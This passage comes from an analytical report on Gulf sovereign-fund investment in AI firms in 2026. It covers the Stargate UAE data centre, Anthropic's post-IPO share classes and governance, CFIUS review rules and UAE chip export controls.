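It soon became unclear whether the arrangements would last. The chips approved in November 2025 came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security says the rule of July 2026 dropped those conditions, along with limits on remote access from China, and that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a less sweeping change, in which only approved entities can get advanced AI chips. Washington may therefore have kept control over who buys the chips while giving up some control over what buyers do with them. It rewrote the terms within eight months, and a company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have had to accept the new ones, whatever it had expected when it started building.

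### OpenAI's Abu Dhabi project in late 2026

OpenAI planned to have the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE running in 2026. In December 2025 the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected this phase to be complete by the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The phase seems to have missed that date, since a newswire release of 17 November 2026 on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), still described the 200 megawatts as due by the end of the year.

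The larger plan has changed more. Reuters' sources said in September that the first phase would go ahead with added protection against air attack, but that the other four gigawatts would probably be spread across the country instead of sharing one campus. Officials were considering underground sites and air defences. Iran's armed forces had released a video in April naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI said it was making "good progress". Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt alone at $30 billion, the figure Hancock gave for the whole campus.

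OpenAI has meanwhile become more involved with Abu Dhabi's government. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements the company signed there on 2 November 2026. In one project, OpenAI's models run on chips inside the UAE and help officials check applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions. In another, Mubadala will use AI to look for investments and assess their risks. A G42 subsidiary also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati businesses, schools and government bodies.

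### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks it is wrong to enrich an authoritarian government will object even if that government gains no say over Anthropic. But much of the rest depends on whether passive investors, who get a financial return but no board seat, special information or say in decisions, gain influence anyway. If they do, the critics of Gulf money have a much stronger case, and Anthropic's distinction between money and control becomes harder to defend.

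It also matters whether a company that takes Gulf money can keep refusing other forms of cooperation. OpenAI's Abu Dhabi data centre followed MGX's backing by four months, but OpenAI wanted the data centre, so the sequence is not evidence of pressure. Anthropic is a better test because Amodei wrote down in advance what the company would refuse. If it eventually agrees to a Gulf data centre to keep its investors, the critics will say it should never have taken the money, while the advocates of partnership will say it should have negotiated a full partnership from the start.

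## Whether Gulf shareholders gain influence over Anthropic

Anthropic's share structure gives outside investors very little formal power, and no Gulf fund is known to be exempt from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock, two that carry a claim on profits and three that exist only to distribute votes.

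| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors; no general vote | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No general vote, unless the law requires one | Yes |
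| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

### Votes and board seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three in the general vote. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, so shareholders cannot vote a trustee in or out.

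A fund that owned 3% of the Class A shares would have about 1.5% of the general vote, because all Class A shares together carry 49.9% of it. The fund would have no vote on the four directors whom the trust elects. It could not change the result for the other three seats either, because the founders' company holds the remaining 50.1% of the general vote and can outvote all the Class A shareholders combined.

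After the flotation, Amazon had 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google had 13.4%, both in Class N, so Class A shares were at most 72% of the total. If a fund owns 3% of the company and all its shares are Class A, it has at least 4.2% of that class and 2.1% of the general vote, and the founders would still outvote it.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This weakens the trust as a check on Anthropic's management but does not help the Gulf funds, since only insiders have this power. Delaware law still gives outside shareholders some protections, such as a separate vote on certain charter changes that would harm their class. They could use these protections to block a change, but not to make Anthropic build a data centre or drop a policy.

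### What the Gulf funds hold

Neither Anthropic nor the Gulf funds appear to have said which class of shares the funds own. The shares MGX bought in the flotation must be Class A, the only class on sale to the public. The funds' earlier shares are probably Class A too, because Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners".

A company going public in the United States has to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. MGX probably owned less than that. Even if its holding was worth $30 billion, including the paper gain of about $20 billion, that would be 3.1% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May, and the company was worth more by November. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of fifteen key investors, includes Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC but no Gulf fund.

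The Reuters list also includes Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that gained representation on Anthropic's board after leading a $450 million round in May 2023. The round that MGX co-led in February 2026 was more than sixty times as large. Yet there is no report that MGX, Mubadala or QIA received a board seat, the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, or a side agreement.

A private promise is harder to rule out. Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement with its S-1, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Investors' rights agreements often entitle larger investors to a private company's financial statements, usually until it goes public. ATIC Third accepted an earlier investors' rights agreement when it bought its shares in 2024, so it may have received such statements. Whether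 any Gulf fund received more than that is not public.

The shares that ATIC Third bought predate the 2026 classes. Press reports described FTX's shares as non-voting. If that is correct, Mubadala paid $500 million for a stake that gave it no say in Anthropic's affairs. The purchase agreement bound each buyer to a voting agreement among Anthropic's shareholders, but this does not establish that these shares carried votes. It is also unclear which class they later became.

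It is also unclear how much of Anthropic that block now represents. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a price of $259.14 a share for the February 2026 round. The November offering price was only $83, even though Anthropic had become more valuable since February, so the company must have split its shares. Multiplying ATIC Third's 16.7 million shares by $83 would therefore greatly understate their value.

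The February share price is a safer basis. At a valuation of $380 billion, it implies about 1.47 billion shares, of which 16.7 million would be 1.1%. Counting only dilution from funding rounds gives about twice that percentage. Other share issues or an earlier stock split could explain the gap. If the shares now carry votes, the block has somewhere around 1% of the general vote on either figure.

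### When CFIUS can review a small stake

CFIUS can review a foreign investment of any size that gives the investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review some smaller investments, under a law that Congress passed in 2018. The business has to deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and Anthropic probably qualifies. The investment also has to give the foreign investor at least one of the following:

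- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat or observer on the board, or the right to nominate someone
- a part in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

Financial statements do not count as technical information. A fund that owned 3% of Anthropic's ordinary shares and had no other rights would therefore normally be outside the committee's jurisdiction, even if a foreign government owned the fund. Most filings are voluntary. One mandatory kind applies when an investor in which a foreign state has a large interest is acquiring at least 25% of the votes.

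The "purely financial" investment that Amodei described to staff in July 2025 closely fits these rules. Anthropic therefore had a practical reason, as well as a principled one, to refuse the Gulf funds special rights: a review can delay a deal or lead to conditions on it. It still has reason to refuse, since giving a fund a board observer later could trigger a review.

No CFIUS review of a Gulf stake in Anthropic is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that none took place, because the law keeps filings confidential. The 2024 purchase agreement did not make CFIUS clearance a condition of the sale, which suggests the parties did not think they needed it. If there was no review, no outside body has checked that these investments are as passive as Anthropic intended.

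### Influence without a vote

Amodei conceded that the hope of future investment would give Gulf funds "some soft power." The concession is significant because he was arguing for taking the money and had no reason to exaggerate the drawback. A list of shareholders' votes would not show this kind of power.

This kind of influence depends on how much Anthropic needs the investor. MGX was not hard to replace in the May 2026 round. The announcement from GIC (2026) lists it among eighteen "significant investors", behind the ten firms that led or co-led the round. The Intercept, in an otherwise hostile article, says the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited because MGX invested late. That may be right, but the reason is weak, since MGX already had a stake before February and Mubadala had bought its shares in 2024.

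Anthropic has also become much less dependent on any single fund. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Zinner reports that the flotation and a private sale of shares to suppliers and other technology companies added about $117 billion after costs. Bloomberg reported that investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering the public, so MGX was competing with many other buyers when it bought more shares in the flotation.

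Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. If its revenue falls short, it will have to raise capital again, and few investors can provide as much as Abu Dhabi. MGX's first fund alone raised $49 billion. But Anthropic is now listed and can sell shares to the public, so a refusal from one fund would do less damage than it might have done in 2025.

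The listing also has a disadvantage, which is that Anthropic has less control over who owns its shares. In May 2026, while it was still private, it warned investors that transfers without the board's approval were void, according to Caproasia. A Gulf fund can now build up a larger holding on the stock market without asking. It would not gain control, because of the founders' 50.1%, but a large enough holder could push down the price by selling. Anthropic's managers might care about that, particularly when they wanted to raise more money.

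Contracts can give more leverage than shares. Google has no general vote, but it can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, as Rijo reports. Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent for its chips at 9% interest, which rises to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

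No Gulf fund is known to have a comparable contract. MGX has a more distant connection as an investor in SpaceX. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. But a minority investor has no obvious way to cut off one of SpaceX's customers.

If a state fund can gain influence over Anthropic by supplying capital, Singapore's GIC has more opportunity to do so than MGX or QIA. Besides owning shares, GIC is working with the Australian financial group Macquarie to pay for new data centres in the United States that Anthropic will rent, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. GIC's money also gives Anthropic an alternative to Gulf funding for projects that cost billions.

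### Data centres and chip exports since 2025

By late 2026 Anthropic had not announced a data centre in the Gulf. Channel Insider lists recent agreements including $45 billion with the cloud company Nscale, $10 billion for a data centre in Norway and $9.1 billion over twenty years with Riot Platforms. It describes none of them as being in the Gulf. The Norwegian contract departs from Anthropic's 2025 statement that the supply chain for frontier AI should be on American soil, but the hardware will be in a democracy.

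Anthropic came closest to changing course in October 2025, when its reported search for computing capacity in the region coincided with the funding talks with MGX. The timing is consistent with pressure from investors, though there is no account of an investor asking for a data centre. It is also consistent with a company short of computers meeting everyone who might supply them.

Anthropic's shareholders may never have pressed it, so this record does not prove that the company resisted them. The war with Iran gave American companies a separate reason to hesitate.

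Amazon still plans to make up to 50 megawatts of capacity available in a Saudi AI zone by 2028, and Microsoft said its Saudi data centre region would open to customers in November 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Both companies sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so Claude could run on Gulf hardware without Anthropic agreeing to build anything. That would make Anthropic's refusal less meaningful in practice.

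Commercial pressure to build abroad is also growing. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. It adds that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are trying to attract the projects that American communities turn away. If Anthropic eventually built in the Gulf, it would have plausible reasons unrelated to MGX or QIA, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether either investor had influenced the decision.

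Anthropic's position on chip exports is less clear. In spring 2025 it publicly supported the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including the Gulf states. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Anthropic has continued to call for controls, but its May 2026 policy paper concentrates on China, as The Intercept notes, and does not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. Anthropic does not appear to have taken a public position when Washington eased controls for the UAE two months later.

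Anthropic may have kept quiet about this to avoid offending a shareholder, or because it had already lost the argument over Gulf chips and had a dispute with the Pentagon to deal with. Comparing what it said about the UAE before and after the investments might help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. No known document or witness connects Anthropic's silence to its Gulf investors, but a private request would be unlikely to leave public evidence. Even Amodei's own reasoning about Gulf money became public only through a leak.
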